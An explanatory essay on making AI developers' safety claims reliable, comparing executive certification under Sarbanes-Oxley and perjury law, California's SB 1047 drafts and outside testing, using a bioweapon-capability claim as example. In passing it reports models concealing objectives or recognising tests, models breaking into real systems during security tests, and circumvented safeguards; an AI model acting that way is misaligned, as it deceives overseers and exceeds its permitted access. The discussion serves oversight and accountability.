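# Sworn legal attestation and technical verification of AI developers' safety claims

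## Two ways to hold a developer to a safety claim

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety claims, which are statements about how dangerous those models are, how well their safeguards work and whether staff followed the company's own safety rules. Customers, insurers and governments act on these claims, usually without any way to check them. Lawmakers have begun to intervene, and by August 2026 three US states had enacted statutes on developers' safety frameworks, as the advocacy group ARI (2026) noted.

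There are two main ways to make safety claims more reliable. An executive can sign the claim under legal penalty, as the heads of US public companies have done for their financial reports since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and as early drafts of California's SB 1047 would have required for AI. Alternatively, people from outside the company can test the model and inspect the company's records. The preprint *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) compares AI today with accounting before the Act, and describes developers as reporting on themselves with neither independent verification nor personal liability for misrepresentation. This slightly overstates the lack of verification. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used non-public material to review part of a risk report by the developer Anthropic in May 2026, and judged in its original review that the report did not adequately support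 its conclusion. But METR could do this only because Anthropic chose to share the material.

### One claim, three parts

Suppose a developer releases a model with this statement: "Our model gives no meaningful help in making a biological weapon, and we followed our framework in testing it." Real developers publish similar statements. The framework is the developer's frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models. The statement combines a measurement, a judgment about risk and a claim of compliance.

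The claim of "no meaningful help" rests on a measurement. For example, the developer might have given the model a set of questions about laboratory work with viruses, and the model might have answered 40% of them correctly. An executive can vouch for that number as for any figure in the company's accounts. An outside tester with the same questions and the same version of the model can rerun the test and compare the results.

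Someone at the company then decided that 40% amounts to no meaningful help. This judgment depends on who might try, how far such answers would get a novice, and what else the novice would need. A signature offers little assurance that the judgment is right, because the signer can swear only to hold the opinion and to know of nothing that contradicts it, and has not lied if the opinion is sincere but wrong. Here too, tests are better at refuting the claim than supporting it. Getting the model to guide a novice through a dangerous step refutes it, but a tester who fails to do this may have asked in the wrong way.

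In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that behavioural tests can establish that a model has a capability but not that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. They accept behavioural tests for narrow limits on what a model can do, but not for limits on catastrophic capability, a category that includes the bioweapon claim. They call a safety claim "fragile", though it may still be true, if no independent party can reproduce the check or if the evidence does not support the inference drawn from it.

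Informed people can also judge much the same evidence differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers among other things the risk that AI models will automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Neither a perjury charge nor another round of tests would obviously settle such a disagreement.

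"We followed our framework" is a claim about which tests staff ran, on which version of the model, and whether they finished before release. An executive either knows this or can find out, so sworn attestation suits the claim well. A tester who can only send questions to the finished model learns almost nothing about it and would need internal records and interviews. Both methods also depend on how the developer wrote the framework, because hardly any conduct would breach a promise of "appropriate" testing.

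The bioweapon claim can be true either because the model lacks the knowledge or because filters block its dangerous answers. The post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes a shift from the first kind of claim to the second. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all came to say that their most powerful models might have dangerous biology capabilities, and relied on safeguards to argue that the models were safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. A check of the claim must therefore cover the filters as well as the model, including whether the filters are switched on.

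### What the public can see

Developers describe their safety tests in model reports, also known as model cards or system cards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined how far a reader can judge the bioweapon claim from such reports. It scored three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a checklist of what outsiders need in order to interpret chemical and biological tests. The reports were among the most detailed available at the time, but all three failed seven of the 23 criteria in the comparison. None gave full details of how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, and none stated concretely what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong.

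Such omissions can change what a result appears to mean. The o3 report gave both o3 and its predecessor o1 a score of 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. SecureBio recommends the harder version, but it published that recommendation only after the o3 report came out. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

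More disclosure would help, but a reader could see every score and still not know how the developer got from the scores to "no meaningful help". The post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies usually do not explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety.

Some of the secrecy is also legitimate. A full account of how a model might help someone make a weapon could be useful to a weapon-maker, and developers have trade secrets to protect. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, conclude that transparency alone cannot give the public well-founded trust, since many important details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. They add that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld unfavourable findings.

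Experts with privileged access face a similar problem when they report their findings. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers access to extensive internal data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust, but they are trusting METR rather than the developer.

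### Statements, signatures and checks

The different ways of backing a claim are easy to confuse, partly because lawyers, accountants and engineers use the same words for different things.

| Form | Who provides it | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain public statement | The developer, in a blog post or model report | Reputation, and general laws against fraud and deception |
| Unsworn certification with liability | An officer or the company, in a signed document | Penalties that a statute attaches to a false certification |
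| Sworn attestation | A named person, under oath or penalty of perjury | Criminal prosecution for a knowing lie |
| Technical verification | Someone other than the developer | Tests of the model, or inspection of systems and records |
| Audit | An outside examiner who follows a structured process | Evidence, and a written opinion based on it |

"Attestation" on its own means either kind of signed statement, in which the signer says that something is true and the signer or the company faces a penalty if it is false. A sworn attestation does not always need a notary. Where federal law calls for a sworn written statement, *28 U.S. Code § 1746* generally lets a person sign a dated declaration "as true under penalty of perjury" instead, with the same legal force. Prosecutors can charge a false declaration as perjury even though the signer took no oath, according to the Department of Justice's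 *Perjury Cases*, part of an archived manual for federal prosecutors.

A Sarbanes-Oxley certification is not sworn in either sense. The chief executive and the finance chief sign a written statement without taking an oath, and wilfully false certification is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison, under the provision reproduced in FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*. Some executives did have to swear to their companies' reports in the summer of 2002, when Sarbanes-Oxley passed, which may explain some of the confusion. On June 27, the US securities regulator, the SEC (2002), ordered them to file statements "in writing, under oath" about recent reports. The order applied once, to 947 companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion, according to *CEOs and CFOs Required to Certify SEC Reports*, a note from that August by the law firm Faegre Drinker.

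Engineers use "attestation" differently, to mean a cryptographic proof that nobody has altered a file or a piece of hardware. *Position* (2026), a paper on technical standards for AI governance, distinguishes the integrity that such a proof guarantees from truthfulness, which needs outside validation. A tamper-proof record of a test doesn't show that the test was well designed.

Verification is narrower than an audit. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a model or the organisation behind it. An audit is a systematic examination of a company's activities, records, technologies and claims, and may involve both verification and evaluation. Rerunning the virology questions would be verification. An auditor of the bioweapon claim would also ask who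 chose those questions, whether staff tested the version the company released, and what the framework required.

Audits vary widely in how much they take on trust from the company, and readers tend to assume the most thorough kind. Accountants describe an "expectations gap" between what the public believes an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the more limited work auditors do. That gap can produce false assurance, where people are confident in an untrue claim because it passed an audit, and a signature can also create false assurance.

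### Lies, careless errors and honest errors

The bioweapon claim could be false in several ways. In the worst case, the executive lies, publishing the claim even though the safety team reported that the model walked novices through a difficult step. The claim could also be a careless error. Perhaps the team tested an early version, engineers trained the model further before release, and nobody ran the routine check that would have exposed the difference.

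A safety claim can also be wrong because of an honest error that nobody could have caught at the time. For example, a team might do everything that anyone then knew how to do, and a year later a researcher finds a new way to prompt the model into giving dangerous help. Errors like this may be getting more common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

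The law distinguishes these cases by scienter, the state of mind a speaker must have for a false statement to be punished. Perjury requires the speaker to know that the statement is false. Other statutes cover reckless or negligent false statements, and some allow a good-faith defence, which excuses a false statement that the speaker honestly and reasonably believed when making it.

Real cases do not always fit into one class. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on the models. Roughly 50,000 people had access. A flag intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. In February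 2026, while the filters were still off, Anthropic published a risk rating of "very low", which it has since corrected to "low". Its review of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse, though the company wrote that the discovery implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Nothing in that account suggests that anyone at Anthropic knew of the gap in February, so an executive who had sworn to the rating would not have committed perjury. It is harder to say whether the error was careless. The February assessment did not include the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and a simple inventory of where the filters ran would probably have exposed the problem. But the logs that would have given the most obvious warning were missing.

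### Deterrence and detection

A penalty deters false claims by making them unprofitable or frightening to make. Detection means finding out that a claim is false after someone has made it. Signatures mainly serve deterrence and outside checks mainly serve detection, but deterrence also depends on detection.

A developer who cares only about money will lie whenever *G*, the gain from a false claim, is larger than *p* × *F*, where *F* is the penalty and *p* is the chance that someone discovers the falsehood and proves it. Suppose an early release is worth $50 million and the fine is $200 million. If *p* is one in ten, the expected fine is $20 million and lying is profitable. It becomes unprofitable once *p* rises above one in four. Prison affects an individual in a way that a fine does not affect a company, but it deters few people if nobody expects to serve the sentence.

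The value of *p* differs across the parts of the bioweapon claim. Several employees know whether the company followed its framework, and the tests leave records, so a lie about compliance has a fair chance of being discovered. Anyone who can rerun the test could also catch a false score. A dishonest judgment is much safer for the signer, because a prosecutor would have to prove what the signer believed about a question that experts disagree about.

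Deterrence also depends on the kind of error. The threat of punishment cannot prevent a mistake that nobody could have caught, but it can reduce carelessness if the law punishes carelessness or if a nervous signer orders extra checks before signing. A tester, by contrast, can find a model giving dangerous help whether the developer lied or made a mistake.

The prospect of outside review can itself bring errors to light. On July 30, 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling material for METR, the company came across transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth incident in them. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts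 and found no other case as serious. No penalty prompted the discovery, though Anthropic might have caught the omission even without preparing material for METR.

Detection may come too late, since the first proof that a bioweapon claim was false could be an attack. The person who finds the falsehood must also be free to report it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's pre-publication review. They wrote that they expected different terms in future.

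## What a signed certification makes punishable

Several US laws punish false signed statements, but they do not all cover the same falsehoods. Perjury covers only a narrow range. The certifications in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act go further by making executives responsible for how information reaches them as well as for what they say.

### The two Sarbanes-Oxley certificates

Sections 302 and 906 of the Act each require a statement from the chief executive and the finance chief, and companies provide both statements with their annual and quarterly reports. Section 302, which appears in the U.S. Code as an instruction to the SEC, has six parts. In the first three, the signers certify that they have reviewed the report; that, "based on the officer's knowledge", it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact whose absence would make its statements misleading; and that,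 also based on that knowledge, the accounts fairly present the company's finances. The other three parts concern internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's records accurate and carry important information to its top executives.

The form that executives sign includes the qualifier "based on my knowledge", so an executive who unknowingly passes on a falsehood has not certified falsely. By itself, this would reward executives for not asking questions, but the form's statements about controls make it harder to stay deliberately ignorant. Signers must state that they are responsible for the controls, that they designed them to bring material information to their own attention, and that they have recently evaluated whether the controls work. They must also tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about any fraud by managers, however small, and any material weakness, which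 is a flaw in the controls serious enough that a significant misstatement could go unnoticed.

The SEC has used its rules on controls against companies whose technical staff knew something their executives did not. In 2021 it penalised First American Financial, a title insurer, over a software flaw that had exposed hundreds of millions of document images. The company's security staff had found the flaw months before a journalist did, but the executives responsible for its public statements had not heard about it. The SEC charged the company with inadequate disclosure controls, the procedures for getting reportable information to the people who decide what to disclose. It did not accuse anyone of lying. The penalty was just under $500,000, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue.

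Section 906, codified in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, requires the two officers to state that the report fully complies with the reporting requirements of the Securities Exchange Act and fairly presents the company's financial condition and results. The required statement has no knowledge qualifier, but officers commit a crime only if they sign knowing that the report falls short. According to the text on FindLaw, knowingly signing a false certificate carries a fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. If the officer also acts "willfully", the limits rise to $5 million and 20 years. The section does not define "willfully", but courts usually read it in criminal statutes to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful.

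Knowledge can be hard to prove even when the fraud is enormous. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face charges under the Act. He blamed subordinates for the company's false accounts. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and several testified against him, but a jury acquitted him in 2005.

A false section 302 certificate is mainly a civil matter. The SEC can use it to show that an officer is unfit to run a public company, according to *SOX302 Certifications* (2020), a law-firm memo. Under section 304, if misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, the chief executive and the finance chief must repay a year's bonuses and their profits from selling company shares. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that they must pay even if the misconduct was someone else's. This is the Act's toughest rule for signers, since it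 requires no guilty knowledge. But it would seldom apply to AI safety, because a developer could be badly wrong about bioweapons risks without having to restate its accounts.

No executive can personally check everything in a large company's report, so many companies use sub-certification. Before each report, the finance chief asks division heads to sign statements about their own parts of it, and they ask the same of their managers. According to the memo, Section 302 does not bind these lower-level signers. They can still lose their jobs and may face charges under other laws if they assist a fraud.

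In an AI company, the chain of sub-certifications might run from the chief executive to the head of safety to the engineer who ran the virology questions. That engineer is the person most likely to know whether the tested version was the released one, and sub-certification creates a dated record of the engineer's answer. It also protects senior executives, who can point to their subordinates' signed assurances if the claim turns out to be false.

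### Perjury and the literal truth

Under the main federal perjury statute, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant made a false statement under oath or penalty of perjury, did not believe it, and acted wilfully. A false statement made through confusion, bad memory or carelessness is therefore not perjury. The statement must also be material, meaning that it could have influenced the decision it was made for. Under an old rule of evidence, the uncorroborated word of a single witness is not enough to prove that the statement was false. The maximum sentence is five years, compared with twenty for wilfully signing a false section 906 certificate.

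The statute also applies only where the law provides for an oath or a sworn declaration, so an executive probably cannot create a risk of prosecution by adding "under penalty of perjury" to a blog post. A legislature would first have to require or permit a sworn statement about AI safety.

Even a deliberately misleading answer may not be perjury. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer at a bankruptcy hearing asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but he had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned his perjury conviction, holding that the statute does not cover a literally true answer, even if the witness intends it to mislead. The Court reasoned that the lawyer was responsible for noticing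 the evasion and asking again.

The person who drafts a safety certificate has to anticipate evasive answers, because a printed form leaves no chance for follow-up questions. If the form asked only whether the developer had tested the model for biological risks, a company that had tested an early version and then kept training it could answer "yes".

### When an opinion counts as false

Securities law is stricter about half-truths. Section 302 covers omissions that make a report misleading, and in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) the Supreme Court explained how the same idea applies to statements of opinion. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. A company files this document before it sells shares to the public. The government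 later accused Omnicare of taking kickbacks. Investors sued under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes a company liable for material errors in a registration statement, even honest ones.

The Court held that a sincere opinion does not become a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still lead to liability if the speaker does not hold it, or if it contains a false fact, as in "we believe the model is safe because it failed every test question" when it had answered some correctly. An opinion can also mislead by omission, because readers assume that a company has some basis for it. A company that says it believes its conduct is lawful may mislead them if it never consulted a lawyer or knows that the government disagrees.

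This does not oblige a company to publish every fact that weighs against its statements. In *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), a federal appeals court rejected claims against a drug maker that had expressed confidence in a drug's approval without disclosing that the regulator had repeatedly criticised its trial design. The court reasoned that sophisticated investors would expect some back-and-forth with the regulator. An AI developer could make a similar argument about one tester's dissenting memo. The argument would be weaker if its whole safety team had disagreed, or if nobody had tested the released model.

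### Which versions of the bioweapon claim escape

If a developer makes its bioweapon claim in both a sworn declaration to a regulator and a document for investors, the legal outcome depends heavily on how its lawyers word the claim.

| Wording | The facts | Perjury | Securities law |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The released model scored 40% on the virology test." | Staff recorded 55%, and the signer knew | Yes, if material | Yes, if material to investors |
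| The same sentence | 40% is correct, but staff chose an easier version of the test | No, because it is literally true | Possibly, as a half-truth |
| "The model gives no meaningful help." | The safety team told the signer that it helped novices | In principle, but the signer can argue about "meaningful" | Likely, if emails or minutes show what the signer thought |
| "We believe the model gives no meaningful help." | The signer is sincere, but nobody tested the released version | No | Possibly, because readers would assume that someone had |
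| "To my knowledge, we followed our framework." | Engineers skipped a test and told nobody | No | Difficult against the signer, though the SEC could question the company's controls |
| "We are committed to rigorous testing." | Testing was hurried and thin | No | Rarely, because courts treat such phrases as too vague for anyone to rely on |

A drafter can close most of these gaps by requiring specifics. The certificate could name the model version and test dates, attach every result, and state that no staff member had reported a contrary finding to the signer. An executive who knowingly signed a false version would have few excuses. But readers would still have to decide whether the listed facts show that the model is safe. A broader statement, such as "no meaningful help", addresses the public's concern directly, but is much harder to prosecute if false.

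Neither column covers every honest error, because a properly tested and sincerely held opinion was neither a lie nor misleading when the company published it, even if it later proves wrong.

### What Anthropic's officers sign

When a developer sells shares to the public, some of its safety statements come under these rules. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC on October 26. Anthropic (2026) announced that it took effect on November 18, and the shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against other people's interests and its stated public purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. The form carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".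 SEC staff comment on such documents but do not test models.

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages concern risks. Anthropic told investors almost the opposite of the running example's claim about biological weapons. It wrote that its most capable models had shown "capabilities that could provide meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk as it prepares for IPO*, 2026). It also wrote that its safeguards were incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

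Other passages concern whether Anthropic can measure safety. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic added that its ability to measure alignment, meaning how far models act as their makers intend, "may decline as a result". It also said that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine this work. Ortutay quotes its warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

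The filing also reports events that an outsider could in principle check. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) describes a delay of more than a month in training Anthropic's next base model while the company improved its protection against theft. Four models had reached real computer systems during security tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic said it had since suspended some security tests on unreleased models, and disclosed that the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information about product safety, among other matters.

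Companies are this frank partly because investors can sue them for withholding bad news. They therefore warn about nearly everything, and a warning that safeguards "may fail" is almost impossible to falsify. Courts have set one limit on such warnings, holding in a 2021 case against Google's parent Alphabet that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened. Anthropic's phrase "have been and may in the future again be" avoids that mistake.

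A long list of warnings can still give a poor sense of the danger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), thought Anthropic had played down the danger "quite a lot" by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary ones. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing covers AI's risks to shareholders but omits the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else. That omission largely follows from securities law, which treats a fact as material if a reasonable investor would care about it.

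The two Sarbanes-Oxley certificates do not apply to a registration statement, but the stricter section 11 does. The company is liable for material errors even if they were honest. Its directors and the officers who signed can avoid liability only by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe what the document said. The section therefore punishes carelessness, which perjury law does not. Investors cannot recover more than the offer price. Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), so the theoretical maximum is about $93.5 billion, but investors can recover only their losses. Someone who still holds shares from the offering has no claim, however dangerous the models turn out to be, if the shares trade above $83.

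Starting with Anthropic's first regular report, its chief executive and finance chief must sign both certificates with every annual report (10-K) and quarterly report (10-Q). For the first year or so, a newly listed company may leave out some of the wording on internal control over financial reporting, because the assessment required by section 404 of the Act starts only with the second annual report. The officers must still vouch for disclosure controls from the start.

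These certificates cover financial reporting and disclosure, and neither requires the signers to say that a model is safe. But they also cover any safety claim the company puts in the report. If a 10-K stated that Anthropic's bioweapon filters ran on every platform, the point was material to investors, and the signers knew it was false, they would have signed a false section 302 certificate. They might also have committed a crime under section 906, since a report with a material falsehood arguably does not comply with the Securities Exchange Act.

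The same sentence would carry no certificate in a model report, a blog post or an 8-K, the form on which companies announce sudden events. The general rule against securities fraud can still apply to statements outside certified reports, but investors who sue under it must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless. These rules also apply to Alphabet and Meta, whose shares have traded for years. A developer that has never sold shares to the public usually files no certified reports.

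Anthropic's missing filters are an example of a failure that certification could leave unpunished. If Anthropic had already been a listed company in February 2026 and had put its "very low" risk rating in a certified annual report, the words "based on my knowledge" would have protected the signers, who apparently did not know that the filters were off. The SEC could have asked whether the disclosure controls were adequate, as it did with First American. But First American's staff had found their flaw and failed to pass the information upward, whereas nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about the filters, so procedures for passing information upward would have been of little use.

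### Copying Sarbanes-Oxley for AI

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI*, the preprint that likens today's AI industry to accounting before 2002, proposes extending the Act's main parts to AI developers. Executives would personally certify claims about their models, independent auditors would check those claims, companies would have to maintain internal controls, and a new body would oversee the system. The preprint's main examples of harm are suicides and psychosis linked to chatbots rather than weapons, so it adds two rules with no counterpart in accounting. Companies would have to disclose the human-like features they design into their products, and they could not shift blame for harm onto an AI system by treating it as a legal person.

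The preprint's criticism that developers face no personal liability for misrepresentation has applied less to Anthropic since November. It still applies to most safety claims, because developers publish them outside certified reports.

The analogy is weakest on standards. Accountants follow generally accepted accounting principles, which set detailed rules on matters such as when a sale counts as revenue. Two competent accountants with the same records should reach similar figures, so others can check an executive's certification that the accounts are fair. Developers have no comparable rules on how much help counts as "meaningful", how hard testers must try to draw out a dangerous ability, or what score is too high. STREAM lists what a report on chemical and biological tests should contain, but it does not set a passing score. If an executive certified that a model report "fairly presents"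 the risk of a bioweapon, prosecutors would have no shared standard for judging that claim.

Accounting standards settle less than this contrast implies. Accounts depend on judgments, such as how many borrowers will default, and courts do not treat compliance with professional standards as conclusive. In *United States v. Simon* (1969), a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of three accountants over a misleading footnote, although expert witnesses had testified that it met professional standards. The accountants knew that the head of the client company was taking its money, and the footnote did not disclose this. Courts can therefore punish someone for hiding a known fact even without a settled standard, and could do the same to a developer that hid an alarming test result. Standards matter more when everyone has been honest and the dispute is over whether a judgment was reasonable.

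A legislature could avoid part of the problem by having executives certify only that the company followed its own framework, which would serve as the standard. But developers write their own frameworks and can loosen them before anyone signs, whereas a company cannot rewrite accounting principles to suit its results.

The parts on controls would transfer more easily. An executive can certify that safety staff have a channel for reporting to top executives, that the company has tested this channel, and that outside reviewers have been told about every serious gap. None of this requires agreement on what counts as safe. Section 303 of the Act, which makes it unlawful for officers and people acting under their direction to mislead an auditor, would also be easy to adapt. It currently covers only accountants who audit financial statements, so an executive who deceived an outside tester of an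 AI model would not breach it.

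## SB 1047 and the retreat from perjury

California came close to making AI executives swear to their companies' safety work. Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered developers of the largest models. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Its drafts included a penalty of perjury until August, when Wiener amended the bill to remove it. The governor vetoed the amended bill, and California and New York later passed laws that rely on fines rather than sworn statements.

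### What the officer would have signed

The spring drafts let a developer certify a model's safety under penalty of perjury before training it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, describes a "positive safety determination" that developers had to attempt before training. To make one, a developer had to conclude that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability and certify this under penalty of perjury to the Frontier Model Division, a new state agency. A developer that could not do so had to adopt safeguards and file an annual certification of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The April 16 draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) expressly required the annual certification to be under penalty of perjury as well. It also made the early determination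 optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption". Both drafts excused a good-faith error in the determination if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied with the other rules.

The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "catch-22", because a developer cannot test a model's abilities without first training it. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), quoted the complaint and proposed abolishing the exemption. The committee also saw little reason to exempt some of the largest models from the bill altogether. From then on, the bill required every covered developer to certify compliance but no longer required any of them to swear to the abilities of an untrained model.

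The California Legislature's July 3 draft of SB 1047 required a certification within 30 days of a model's release and every year after that. The certification had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them. The signing officer also had to explain how he or she had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed, the tests behind the certification and any outsiders relied on. An oath suits this explanation better than the other items because officers know what they have read.

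| Version (2024) | What the developer signs | Maximum civil penalty | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 20 | A safety determination under penalty of perjury, or an annual certification of compliance | 10% of development cost excluding labour, then 30% for later violations | Where appropriate |
| July 3 | An annual certification of compliance under penalty of perjury | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | Every year from 2028 |
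| As passed in August | An annual statement of compliance, without an oath | The same percentages, but only for actual harm, theft or an imminent threat to public safety | Every year from 2026 |

The enrolled bill, the final text that the California Legislature sent to the governor, required developers to send the Attorney General "a statement of compliance with the requirements of this section" each year, still signed by the chief technology officer or a more senior officer. The contents barely changed, but the statement had to give "an assessment of" the possible harms, which is closer to an opinion than the July certification's requirement to give the harms themselves.

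The bill no longer required the signature to be under oath, but its audit clause became stricter. From January 1, 2026, two years earlier than in the July draft, developers would have had to hire a third-party auditor every year "to perform an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this section". The auditor would have seen unredacted material and assessed the company's internal controls, and the lead auditor would have signed the report. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy, let the Attorney General see the full one, and keep its test results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. If nobody had been harmed, an auditor could still have been fined for knowingly misrepresenting something important in the report, but a developer could not have been fined for lying in its own statement.

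### Could anyone honestly swear to it?

Opponents argued that nobody could honestly sign a safety certificate, because nobody can be certain that a model is safe. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that the limited duty exemption would make developers "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that researchers at Caltech called the task "virtually impossible".

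By the summer, the bill required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as not meaning "full certainty or practical certainty". It never required a guarantee, so Brookings lists the complaint that it did among the ways opponents misrepresented the bill. The exemption the coalition objected to had set a stricter test, but it was optional from April and had been removed by July.

The objection is partly right. The officer had to certify compliance with an entire section of the bill, and one of its subsections banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Certifying compliance therefore meant swearing, in effect, that the model's risk was not unreasonable. Experts can disagree about that judgment even when they see the same evidence, as METR and Anthropic did over automated AI research. The drafters could have avoided the problem by limiting the oath to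 facts about the protocol and the tests.

### Could an honest mistake lead to prison?

The charge that attracted most attention came from the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, which warned in a letter also signed by about 140 AI start-ups that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (Silicon Republic, *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*). Wiener replied in a public letter on July 1. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," he wrote, and neither are wrong predictions about a model's performance or harms that a model causes. He pointed out that Californians already risk perjury charges if they lie on a tax return or a driving licence application. The argument had become bitter by then, and Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is".

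Wiener was right about the central legal point, since perjury requires a knowing falsehood and someone who fails to foresee a misuse has not told one. But under section 125 of California's Penal Code, swearing without qualification to something one does not know to be true is equivalent to swearing to something one knows to be false. A sincere but mistaken belief remains a defence, but an officer who certified compliance without knowing whether the company had complied could have faced a perjury charge. The clause might therefore have covered some extreme carelessness as well as outright lies.

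Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, made a more careful version of Y Combinator's argument in a letter to Wiener on August 2. It accepted that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct, but objected that the certificate covered such imprecise matters that officers would have to judge which risks to list, and might be charged for omitting "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood". A conviction on those facts seems unlikely. The form covered only harms the model might "reasonably" cause, so an officer who left out a risk because it seemed remote would have believed the certificate was true. A prosecutor would need evidence that the officer thought otherwise, such as a reply to a warning from the safety team.

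The firm was more persuasive in predicting that lawyers would tell nervous signers to list every conceivable risk, "diluting their informational value". It cited accounting research in which analysts made worse decisions once disclosures passed a certain volume. The 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's share prospectus suggest that the worry is realistic, although the pressure there came from investors' lawsuits rather than perjury law. Padding would have been less useful in the part of the certificate about the officer's own checks, because an officer who never read the test results couldn't hide that by listing more risks.

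Brookings reports that some critics feared an ambitious prosecutor would misuse the clause. Perjury is hard to prove, which protects defendants at trial, but an investigation can damage a career even if the case never reaches a jury. In California, elected county district attorneys bring most felony cases, so the Attorney General might not have been able to stop a weak one. Taxpayers run the same theoretical risk, but the head of a famous AI company is a more tempting target. Letting only the Attorney General prosecute would have been a narrower remedy.

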